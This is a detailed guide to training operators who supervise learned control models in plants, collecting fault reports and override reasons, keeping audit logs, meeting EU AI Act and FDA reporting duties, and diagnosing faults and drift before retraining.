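Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer-based course and no simulator session. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would quickly recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure they had memorised for that fault. But when false sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, they also set off other warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

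The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew used them on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but could not then move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. Flight data indicate that they restored the power. Regulators had not required MAX pilots to practise this situation in a simulator.

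Inadequate training was only part of the cause of the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had also let MCAS act repeatedly on a single sensor's reading. The redesigned software compares two sensors and limits how often it can act. The US regulator also required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again. For an industrial owner, the case is a strong reason to tell operators about every automatic function that can move equipment, and to have them practise the override in the conditions where they would need it rather than rely on a bulletin.

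### A course in five steps

The course below is for the imaginary office campus in the sample acceptance sheet. Its durations and pass marks are examples, and a faster or more dangerous process would need stricter ones.

| Step | What operators do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classroom, one day | Learn the model's inputs, training conditions, limits and fallback | Names the main missing inputs from memory, explains every fallback trigger, and sorts 9 of 10 situations correctly into familiar and unfamiliar |
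| 2. Simulator, two days | Run the plant by hand and with the old rules, then supervise the model as it makes planted errors | Handles 9 of 10 planted faults in time and rejects no more than 2 of 40 good recommendations |
| 3. Supervised shifts, two weeks | Work on the real plant beside a qualified operator | Completes a planned takeover, four hours on the old rules and a return to the model, all without help |
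| 4. Refresher, every six months | Repeat manual operation and meet new planted faults | Reaches the same marks as in step 2 |
| 5. Briefing after each model update | Learn what changed and see examples | Explains the change correctly, and repeats part of step 2 if the model's authority, inputs or fallback changed |

Operators should pass the first three steps before supervising the model alone. An operator who fails a refresher can keep working beside a colleague until the next attempt. If most of a group misses the same planted fault, the owner should check the display first, because even well-trained people will miss a fault if the display hides the evidence.

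#### In the classroom

Operators need little machine learning theory. Mori and colleagues consider some grounding in AI essential, including data quality, performance figures and a system's limits, but suggest that practical experience with the specific tool may matter more. The best training material for a plant is probably recordings of the model in operation. Trainers could show harmless surprises, such as the valve movements that worried operators at Yokkaichi, alongside episodes in which the model was wrong, and ask the class to tell them apart.

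#### In the simulator

Trainees should run the plant without the model before they run it with the model. Scientific American reports on a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the task, against 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors. An operator who learns the plant with a model in charge could similarly get good results without understanding the plant well.

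The evidence is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better by some quality measures, but the study covered only six doctors. Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on when to introduce AI into training, because the evidence is too limited. Training without the model first is still the safer choice for operators who may have to run a plant without it.

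A simulator does not have to be expensive. Bainbridge writes that a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that still pictures are enough for faults visible on a steady control panel. Faults that show up as changes over time need a moving simulation, and only training for fast, accurate reactions needs a simulator that closely imitates the real equipment. A chilled-water plant changes slowly enough for software on an ordinary computer to cover most of the training course.

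The planted faults could include:

- a flow sensor stuck at a normal value;
- a real pump fault that the model does not flag;
- a setpoint within all the limits but wrong for the weather;
- a confident diagnosis that blames the wrong pump;
- an automatic fallback just before a shift change;
- a chiller that slowly loses capacity while the control loops compensate for it.

The last fault is based on Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a failure until the controller can no longer compensate for it. The water temperature stays normal while the chiller's power use climbs, so operators have to learn to watch how hard the equipment is working as well as the water temperature.

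Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies and using rare faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She points out the irony of training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence when no instruction applies. At least one exercise should present a problem that no written procedure covers.

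Operators should practise handling all these faults in the simulator. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing failures in a live system to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it.

#### Choosing a pass mark

A short test can easily fail a good operator or pass a weak one. Suppose operators must catch at least 9 of 10 planted faults to pass. If the faults are equally hard and independent, an operator who would catch 95% of them in the long run has a 91% chance of passing, while one who would catch 70% has a 15% chance. With only five faults and no mistakes allowed, the better operator's chance falls to 77% and the weaker one's rises slightly to 17%.

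The limit on rejected good recommendations matters as much as the fault score, because without it an operator could pass the test by switching the model off at every opportunity.

#### After an update

A retrained model can behave differently even if its screen looks the same. Suppose the new version runs the cooling towers harder on mild evenings. An operator who does not know this may mistake the change for a fault and switch the model off, or may get used to unusual behaviour and later overlook a real fault. A useful briefing on the update would take about 15 minutes and compare the old and new versions' choices over the same three or four days. It should also tell operators which known errors the update has fixed, so that they can stop working around them.

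### What operators think of it

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports 15 responses to a questionnaire sent to grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that a more volatile power system requires more active balancing work. They saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would require. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made some hesitant.

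Fifteen responses are too few to show how common these views are. They suggest that operators may resist a new model because of the last three systems their employer installed, and a course about the model will not change that. Retiring an old tool when the new one arrives might help more. Operators who want automation in general may also be right to distrust a particular model, so trainers should treat their objections as information about that model.

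Doubts can also lead operators to switch automation off. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. She argues that skill gives operators the confidence that they can take over, and that a job without it is very boring and very responsible. Regular manual practice may therefore make operators more willing to leave a good model running.

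### Fitting the course into existing training rules

Some industries already have rules that can accommodate this training. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires systematic training for grid operators under *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2). In 2010, FERC, the US energy regulator, approved an earlier version that required companies to verify that each operator could perform the assigned tasks and to provide training for emergencies. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) extended the rules to some staff at transmission owners and generator operators, and to support personnel. It also covers emergency training with simulation technology.

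The standard covers tasks, regardless of the technology a company uses. Companies have to keep a list of the real-time tasks that affect reliability, and verify within six months that staff can perform any new or changed task. If a learned model starts recommending how to relieve an overloaded line, checking and, if necessary, rejecting its recommendations belongs on that list. Six months is a long time to work with an unfamiliar model, though, so a company should test its operators before the model goes live.

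Nuclear licensing is much stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each control-room operator individually, after a written exam and an operating test that includes a simulator. Operators then follow a continuous retraining programme, with an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to the job.

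These rules were written for people who regularly operate the plant. A learned model could make them less effective, because an operator could complete every required shift while the model made all the routine adjustments. A licensing programme that allows such a model should therefore count hours spent operating the plant without the model separately from hours on duty.

Most factories and office buildings have no comparable regime, although the EU AI Act's competence duties will apply to those that use high-risk systems. Their owners could adopt a quarterly minimum. On the office campus, each operator might run the plant on the old rules for at least one full shift every three months, and anyone who misses it would work the next such shift beside a colleague. The campus already runs the old rules one day in every 14, or six or seven days a quarter, which is enough for a small team to get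 its practice without switching the model off more often.

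## Collecting fault reports from operators and users

An operator who rejects a bad setpoint solves the problem for only one shift. The model may well propose a similar setpoint the next day, and the colleague on duty may accept it. A fault report records a problem with the model, its data or its interface, so that the people who can repair the system know what the operator noticed.

### What to report

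Operators should be able to report an event without first working out whether the model caused it.

| Kind of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | The model raises the chilled-water setpoint while the building is warming up |
| Missed event | A pump bearing fails without any alarm from the anomaly detector |
| Nuisance alarm | A sepsis alert keeps returning for a patient who is already on antibiotics |
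| Unexplained handover | The old rules take over at 03:10, and the screen gives no reason |
| Bad data | A flow reading has not changed for hours |
| Near miss | A grid operator notices a wrong switching recommendation just before carrying it out |
| Justified override | An operator rejects a setpoint, and a technician later finds the closed valve the operator suspected |

Missed events are the most likely to go unreported, because no alarm appears on the screen. Mechanics often discover them when they find a broken part, such as a bearing, so maintenance staff need access to the report form too. It may take days to confirm that an override was justified, so the operator should be able to add to the report later.

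Nuisance alarms are worth reporting even when the software works as specified. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists examples from a hospital. One alert reminded doctors to check which medicines a patient took at home, but it also appeared when a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. Another, about suicide risk, relied on the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. A log of software errors probably wouldn't show either problem.

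### A one-minute form

The form below, for the imaginary office campus, has four questions that an operator can answer with a tap and one that needs a typed sentence. Filling it in takes about 50 seconds, assuming five seconds for each tap and 30 seconds to type 15 words.

| The operator fills in | Example |
|---|---|
| What kind of event? | Bad data |
| What did you notice? | "Pump 2 has sped up since noon but its flow reading hasn't moved." |
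| What did you do? | Returned to old rules |
| How urgent is it? | Fix today |
| May we contact you? | Yes |

The form's list of event types should include "not sure". The form should also display a phone number for reporting immediate danger, since a written report may go unread for hours.

The software should attach everything it already knows:

| The system attaches | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 July 2026, 14:22, with readings from three hours before to one hour after |
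| Model version | Model 3.2, constraint list 17 |
| Inputs | Pump 2 flow 30 litres per second, unchanged since 11:40; pump speed 90%, up from 60%; water leaving at 9.5 °C and returning at 14.5 °C |
| Output | Chilled-water setpoint of 9.5 °C |
| Controller state | Model in control until 14:21, then old rules |
| Operator action | Pressed "Return to old rules" at 14:21 |

An engineer can estimate the size of the error from this report without visiting the plant. With the flow reading stuck at 30 litres per second, the heat formula from the operators' course gives a cooling load of about 630 kW. If the real flow rose in proportion to the pump's speed, it was about 45 litres per second, and the load was about 940 kW. The model was therefore probably choosing setpoints for a cooling load about a third lower than the real one.

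The operator's sentence is still necessary. The attached readings include dozens of signals, and the operator has pointed out the two that disagree.

### Logs that let someone reconstruct the event

The software can attach this information only if it has been recording it all along. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, though this is one person's opinion and not a survey result. The article also reports that outputs that are uneven or that utilities cannot audit are holding back wider use. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that a robust audit trail of a model's decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one.

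A saved model file is not enough to reproduce an AI system's behaviour. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that behaviour also depends on data, configuration and policies, and that models can give different results from the same input. Some of BCOOLER's choices, for example, were deliberately random. To reproduce one of these choices, engineers would need the readings, the model version, the constraints in force at the time and the random number generator's starting value.

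These records take up little space. A model like BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, sends 12 commands and predicts 25 quantities, or 87 numbers per cycle. At 8 bytes each and 288 cycles a day, a year of records comes to about 73 MB. Storing all 100,000 candidate actions would take about a terabyte a year, but the software can regenerate them from the saved inputs and the random starting value.

Several details decide whether the log is usable:

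- **Original and corrected readings.** If the software replaced a missing value with an older one, the log should contain both the replacement and its age.
- **Proposed and executed commands.** The local controller may have changed or rejected what the model sent.
- **Synchronised clocks.** If the model's clock runs three minutes fast, an operator's override may appear to come before the command that prompted it.
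- **A long enough memory.** The six-month minimum for high-risk systems in the EU would let an owner delete July's records before the next summer, when the same fault may return.

A monthly test can reveal gaps in the log before an accident. An engineer picks an old cycle at random, loads the archived model version and configuration, and runs the model on the logged inputs. If the result differs from the logged command, something is missing.

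The owner also needs access to the records. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract should require regular copies of the logs in a format the owner can read. Otherwise the owner may lose the records if it loses the vendor.

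### Override reasons as a sign of faults

An override reason is the short explanation an operator gives when rejecting a model's output. Operators give these reasons during ordinary work, so the reasons can reveal a fault that nobody thought worth a separate report. Hospitals have collected millions of them, mostly for alerts based on written rules.

The reasons users give for overriding an alert are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose a reason from an 11-option menu. In 37.7% of cases they gave no reason. In 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records who agreed but not what was wrong with the alert. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Of those comments, 68% were meaningless, such as "S" or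 "CCCC", which left about one readable comment per thousand overrides.

A more specific menu can produce better information. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Some of them probably doubted the reading behind the alert, which would make this a data problem rather than a disagreement about treatment. Doctors also wrote 98 comments, often to say that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible, that the recommendation was wrong, or that the alert disrupted their work.

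Irritated comments deserve particular attention. In 2019, Aaron and colleagues found they could identify faulty alert rules by reading the annoyed comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts. A plant engineer could read all the comments once a week, starting with those containing words like "again" or "still wrong".

For a chilled-water plant, the menu could offer "a reading looks wrong", "the model doesn't know about something", "too late", "unsafe" and "I prefer another setting". Operators should also be able to skip the question. A compulsory text box would probably lead to more entries like "CCCC", which are worse than blanks because they make the record look more complete than it is.

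Engineers can also learn from the number of overrides, even when operators give no reasons. Suppose operators normally reject 2% of the model's recommendations, but one week they reject 6 of 100 for a particular pump. If nothing had changed and the decisions were independent, six or more rejections would occur in about 1.5% of weeks, so the pump is worth checking. But an engineer who watches 50 such machines should expect nearly one false signal a week, so it helps to wait for a second unusual week or a comment that points to the same problem.

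Overrides reveal only the mistakes that operators notice, so a very low override rate can mean either that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The planted faults in the operators' refresher tests can help to tell which.

### Choosing reporting channels

| Channel | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the screen | Something the operator has just seen | Misses faults that people discover later or elsewhere |
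| Override reasons | Repeated disagreement with the model | Hurried answers, and none at all when people follow bad advice |
| Shift log | Odd behaviour that develops over several hours | The model's engineers may never read it |
| Confidential scheme | Mistakes that people are afraid to admit | Slow, and difficult to run at a small site |
| Vendor ticket | Software faults that other customers may share | The vendor may not know the plant, and the owner may lose sight of the ticket |
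| Regulator | Serious harm, and patterns across many owners | Covers few events, often with little detail |

Most plants already have a shift log, and operators will keep using it whatever else the owner installs. Having someone copy relevant entries into the fault list each morning is easier than persuading every operator to record each fault twice. One stuck sensor may produce a button report, four overrides and a vendor ticket. These should share an event number so that nobody mistakes them for six separate faults.

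Vendors can compare reports from many sites, but an owner benefits only if the vendor shares what it learns. A contract can require the vendor to tell all customers about a safety-related fault within a fixed time.

#### Confidential reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known confidential scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, pays for it, but the space agency NASA has run it since 1976. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who has made a mistake can therefore report it to an organisation with no power to punish them.

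NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, add the report to a public database, and warn the FAA or the industry if they see a hazard. The FAA does not use these reports to penalise people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, someone who broke the rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension.

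The reports are confidential but not anonymous, so NASA can ask follow-up questions before it removes the name. People choose what to report, and NASA does not verify most of the accounts, so the database is much more useful for discovering how something can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

A single factory cannot easily keep fault reports anonymous. If eight operators work there, everyone knows who was on duty on Tuesday night, even if the report has no name on it. Several plants that use similar models could share a reporting scheme run by a trade association or a university, with reports that leave out the site and the exact date. A large company could run a similar scheme across its own sites, provided the people who receive the reports have no say in promotions or discipline.

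### What the FDA's database shows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs MAUDE, a public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) explains that clinicians and patients may also send in reports. The database shows what can happen when a reporting system designed for hardware has to deal with learned models.

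Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices with AI functions. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. For devices without AI, the equivalent figure was about 85%. Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices overall |
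|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The study's counts for the second row add up to only 65%, but that is still well above the figure for devices overall. Location matters especially for a learned model, because the model may work well in one hospital and poorly in another with different patients. Manufacturers often could not get the missing information afterwards. In one case, the user of a blood glucose meter refused to go through the problem with the company's staff.

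The categories were also unreliable. Two reports were classed as deaths, but their text gave no sign that the device was involved. Another was classed as an injury after a heart analysis gave a false negative for a patient with serious chest pain, although the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst and not to the software.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a device is. The glucose meter had 275 reports, some of which described users' own mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote monitoring platform had only two, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic and colleagues also note that a company may have many reports because it is unusually conscientious. Without knowing how often people use each device, nobody can turn the counts into rates.

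Some faults of learned models cannot be detected from a report about a single patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model is badly wrong, but no individual prediction proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across the group. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. A plant can similarly compare each month's predictions with the readings that followed, whether or not anyone has complained.

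Later studies point to the same difficulties. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or people may notice and report their errors less often. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorts reports up to August 2024 into 27 standard problem categories. One category covers software problems in general, so it combines ordinary programming bugs with a learned model's wrong predictions. An owner designing a fault list should separate the two because they need different repairs.

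### Why people do not report

Effort is one reason, and the meaningless comments from the Saudi hospitals suggest how people respond when a form interrupts their work. A one-minute form with attached data reduces the effort. The high response rate to the TREWS sepsis alerts suggests that prompting people at the right moment may also help, although judging an alert is a different task from explaining a fault.

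Fear of blame also discourages reporting. An operator who reports following a model's bad advice for two hours is also admitting their own mistake. The long use of ASRS is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if they are protected from punishment, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to confidentiality and how much to the waived penalties. An owner can offer a simple version of both by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report, with exceptions for sabotage and working drunk.

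People also stop reporting if they never hear back. A reply can be as short as "You were right, the flow meter was stuck. We replaced it on Thursday." Replying has less evidence behind it than protecting people from punishment, but an owner can test it easily. For three months, half the crews could get a personal reply within two days while the others get the usual monthly summary. If the first group starts sending more useful reports, everyone should get replies.

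People may also fail to report a problem because they don't regard it as a fault. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. Nobody reports a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the regulator never learn that the tool has failed. A plant's owner can check the logs for signs of this, and if operators switch the model off every Monday morning, for example, somebody should ask them why.

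#### Estimating how many faults go unreported

An owner with two separate ways of finding faults can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose operators report 20 faults in a quarter, and an engineer who has not seen their reports finds 30 by checking the logs. Twelve faults are on both lists. If the two methods are independent:

estimated total = 20 × 30 / 12 = 50

The operators found 12 of the engineer's 30 faults, or 40%, so their 20 reports are probably about 40% of a total of about 50. The two lists contain 38 different faults, which leaves about 12 that nobody found. The real total is probably higher, because obvious faults tend to end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither. The estimate is still useful for comparing one quarter with the next, for example after the owner introduces the one-minute form.

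Judging a reporting scheme only by its number of reports is a common mistake. If reports rise from 10 to 20 a month after the owner adds a reporting button, the model may have become worse, or people may have become more willing to report. A manager with a target of fewer reports can meet it most easily by discouraging people from sending them.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

Most of the events in the first table do not have to be reported to any authority. The law mainly requires reports of serious harm, and the deadlines for those reports are short.

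| Rule | Who reports, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system: a serious incident | 15 days |
| Same | Provider: a death | 10 days |
| Same | Provider: a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer: any serious incident, first to the provider | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
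| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Operator of essential or important services: a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month after that for a final report |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturer: a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 if urgent action is needed to protect public health |

The AI Act's reporting periods are upper limits. They start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and an incomplete first report is acceptable if time is short. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. An owner's records should also list these times separately.

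In the United States, the duty to report injuries and malfunctions applies to medical devices with or without AI. According to *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), draft FDA guidance from 2025 adds that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring a device's performance once it is in use. Such monitoring could catch gradual declines in performance that individual reports miss.

#### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

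Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment discussed earlier, removed the requirement for a compulsory template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Indirect harm also counts, such as when a model's wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The provider reports an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where it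 happened.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows these terms. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace. A blackout that ends after six hours would probably not count as irreversible, even if it affected a whole city.

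For electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, the draft limits AI Act reports to violations of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require companies in these sectors to report disruptions. One of its examples is a model that decides where to cut power during a shortage and systematically chooses poorer areas. But another passage says that a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if AI caused it and it is irreversible. The Commission plans to clarify later how the different reporting laws fit together. The Act itself contains a similar exception for medical devices.

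The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. Owners should treat details such as the 24-hour and 5% figures as provisional.

It is also unclear whether anyone has to report yet. *Article 73*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable from that day to AI in certain regulated products. The amendment did not change this date, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and exempts most existing systems, so the duties probably have little practical effect before December 2027. A provider whose system causes serious harm in the meantime should get legal advice at once rather than rely on the postponement.

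#### Preserving the evidence

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the Commission's draft, such alterations can include software updates, configuration changes, overwriting training data and modifying logs. An engineer who retrains a faulty model to fix it before the authorities have been informed could therefore break the law.

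The owner should first return control to the old rules, which makes the plant safe without changing the model. Staff can then copy the model, its configuration and its logs to storage that is excluded from automatic clean-up. The deployer should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the draft makes the deployer responsible for the provider's duties, including the report to the authority. An owner can prepare by keeping the provider's emergency number and the authority's address next to the fault form, and by testing the number during a fallback drill.

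## Turning reports and overrides into repairs

Retraining a learned model is the right repair for some reported faults, but not all, though engineers may want to do it as soon as they receive a report. It cannot fix a stuck flow meter, for example, and if the meter's false readings are in the training data, the new model may be worse than the old one.

### One report from receipt to closure

On the imaginary office campus, an operator reported that pump 2 had sped up while its flow reading stayed the same. The report could go through eight steps:

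1. **Rank it by harm.** The engineer on duty considers what could happen if the fault returned at night with nobody watching. The offices would get too warm, but the chillers' own cutouts would still protect the machines.
2. **Limit the model or switch it off.** The operator has already returned control to the old rules. However, these rules use the same flow reading to decide when to start another chiller, so the shift engineer makes that decision by hand for now.
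3. **Reproduce the event.** The engineer runs the archived model on the logged inputs and gets the logged setpoint of 9.5 °C. With the flow changed from 30 to 45 litres per second and everything else left alone, the model chooses 8 °C. The false reading therefore explains the bad setpoint.
4. **Find the cause.** A technician clamps a portable meter to the pipe, measures 45 litres per second and finds that the fixed meter's transmitter has frozen.
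5. **Repair it.** The technician replaces the transmitter. The engineer adds a check that rejects a flow reading if it stays constant for 20 minutes while the pump's speed changes by more than 10%. The engineer also removes the false readings from the training data.
6. **Retest.** The engineer replays the event and a year of older readings. The new check catches the stuck meter about two hours before the operator did, and rejects good readings only four times in the year.
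7. **Release.** Ana Ruiz, the facility manager, approves the new check, and an operator returns control to the model.
8. **Tell the reporter.** The engineer explains what was wrong, and closes the report after two weeks without a repeat.

The model never changed. If the rerun in the third step had not produced the logged setpoint, the engineer would have had to find out why before going further. The log might have been incomplete, or the surrounding software might have altered the model's output.

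Engineers should rank faults by the harm they could do next time as well as the harm they did this time. A fault that produced a wrong switching recommendation, which a grid operator caught at the last moment, deserves attention before one that left an office warm all afternoon. Engineers should also ask where else the same fault could occur. If one flow meter on a campus needs a new check and there are five others of the same make, all six need it.

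Switching the model off is the simplest response when the cause of a fault is unknown. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts because changes in its patients and care had altered the alert pattern, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). If engineers know which conditions cause the fault, they can instead disable the model under those conditions, narrow its range of setpoints or return it to advisory mode.

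### Finding the cause before retraining

The following order puts quick checks first and leaves model error until last, because each of the other causes can look like a bad model.

| Question | Likely cause if the answer is yes | Repair | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does an independent measurement disagree with a reading? | Sensor fault | Repair the sensor and correct or remove its bad data | Only if the model learned from the bad data |
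| 2. Did a command or reading change on its way between the model, the equipment and the screen? | Interface bug | Correct the software | No |
| 3. Does the equipment respond differently from before? | Changed equipment | Repair it, or accept the change if it is permanent | Only if the change is permanent |
| 4. Did a limit exclude an action that people consider better? | Wrong constraint | Correct the limit with the people who set it | No |
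| 5. Was the output reasonable, given everything known afterwards? | Operator misunderstanding | Improve the screen or the training | No |
| 6. Does the model still choose badly with correct readings and limits? | Model error | Change its data, inputs or design | Usually |

One event can have several causes. A chiller with a dirty heat exchanger may use more power than the model predicts, while a tight constraint prevents the model from using another chiller. The engineer can test these causes by correcting them one at a time in the replay, as with the flow reading. If the model's choice changes only when both are corrected, both repairs are necessary.

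Engineers should be slow to conclude that an operator misunderstood, because that explanation is convenient for the people who built the model. If three operators misread the same screen in a month, the problem is with the screen.

Some model errors appear only in logs from live use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a hospital model whose predictions include respiratory failure. Its risk scores fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as laboratory results grew old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A falling score could therefore reassure staff when the only change was that nobody had ordered a new test. The developers had anticipated this effect, but an earlier offline test had found it to be minor. A plant could have the same problem if its mechanics take oil samples only from machines they suspect are faulty.

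### Sensor drift and daily retraining in BCOOLER

The BCOOLER trials show why engineers need to know about maintenance before they retrain a model. When only one chiller was running, its outgoing water went straight into the common supply pipe, so the thermometers in the chiller and the pipe should have given almost the same reading. Luo and colleagues found that the two readings had drifted apart. After the chillers' sensors were recalibrated, the readings jumped.

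The equipment changed too. Mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning its heat exchanger restores it at once. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the machines.

BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far, which helped them adapt to gradual changes. In one case, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the supply pipe, where the water had to be 45°F or colder. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the water in the pipe therefore measured 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe and saved energy.

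That learned correction becomes an error once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor. A setpoint of 47°F then produces water at 47°F, two degrees above the limit. With three months of data already collected, retraining that night would add only one day of readings from the new conditions, or about 1% of the total, so the networks would probably keep following the old relationship for some time.

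In a better procedure, the technician records the sensor's reading before and after the recalibration. The engineers then shift the older readings by the difference, retrain the model and repeat the unit tests. The plant runs on the old rules until the new model passes. If nobody knows when the sensor began to drift, the engineers may have to discard part of the archive instead.

Luo and colleagues repaired some bad data by recalculating a value or inferring it from other measurements, and dropped the rest from the training set. They made a checklist of the problems at the first site, which made the data review at the second site much quicker. An owner can add each new fault to such a list, so that after one flow meter is repaired, all of them are routinely checked for the same fault.

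### Detecting drift with a CUSUM chart

Operators may not notice a model whose predictions get slightly worse each month. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) cites a study that found strong evidence of declining performance in five models that predicted the risk of heart surgery, based on British data from 2012 to 2019.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small errors until they become hard to dismiss as chance. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. To detect a rising error, engineers calculate one number each day:

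S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k)

Here x_t is the day's average prediction error, the baseline is the normal error, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the chart signals when the sum exceeds a threshold. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from going negative during a long run of good days, which would hide a later decline.

Suppose a model's water-temperature predictions are normally off by 1.0°F, k is 0.25 and the threshold is 2. If the error rises to 1.6°F and stays there, each day adds 1.6 − 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.35 to the sum. The sum reaches 1.75 on day five and 2.10 on day six, when the chart signals.

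Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, explain how to choose these settings. The allowance k is usually half the smallest increase that engineers want to detect quickly, so 0.25 suits an increase of 0.5. Engineers set the threshold according to how often they can accept a false alarm.

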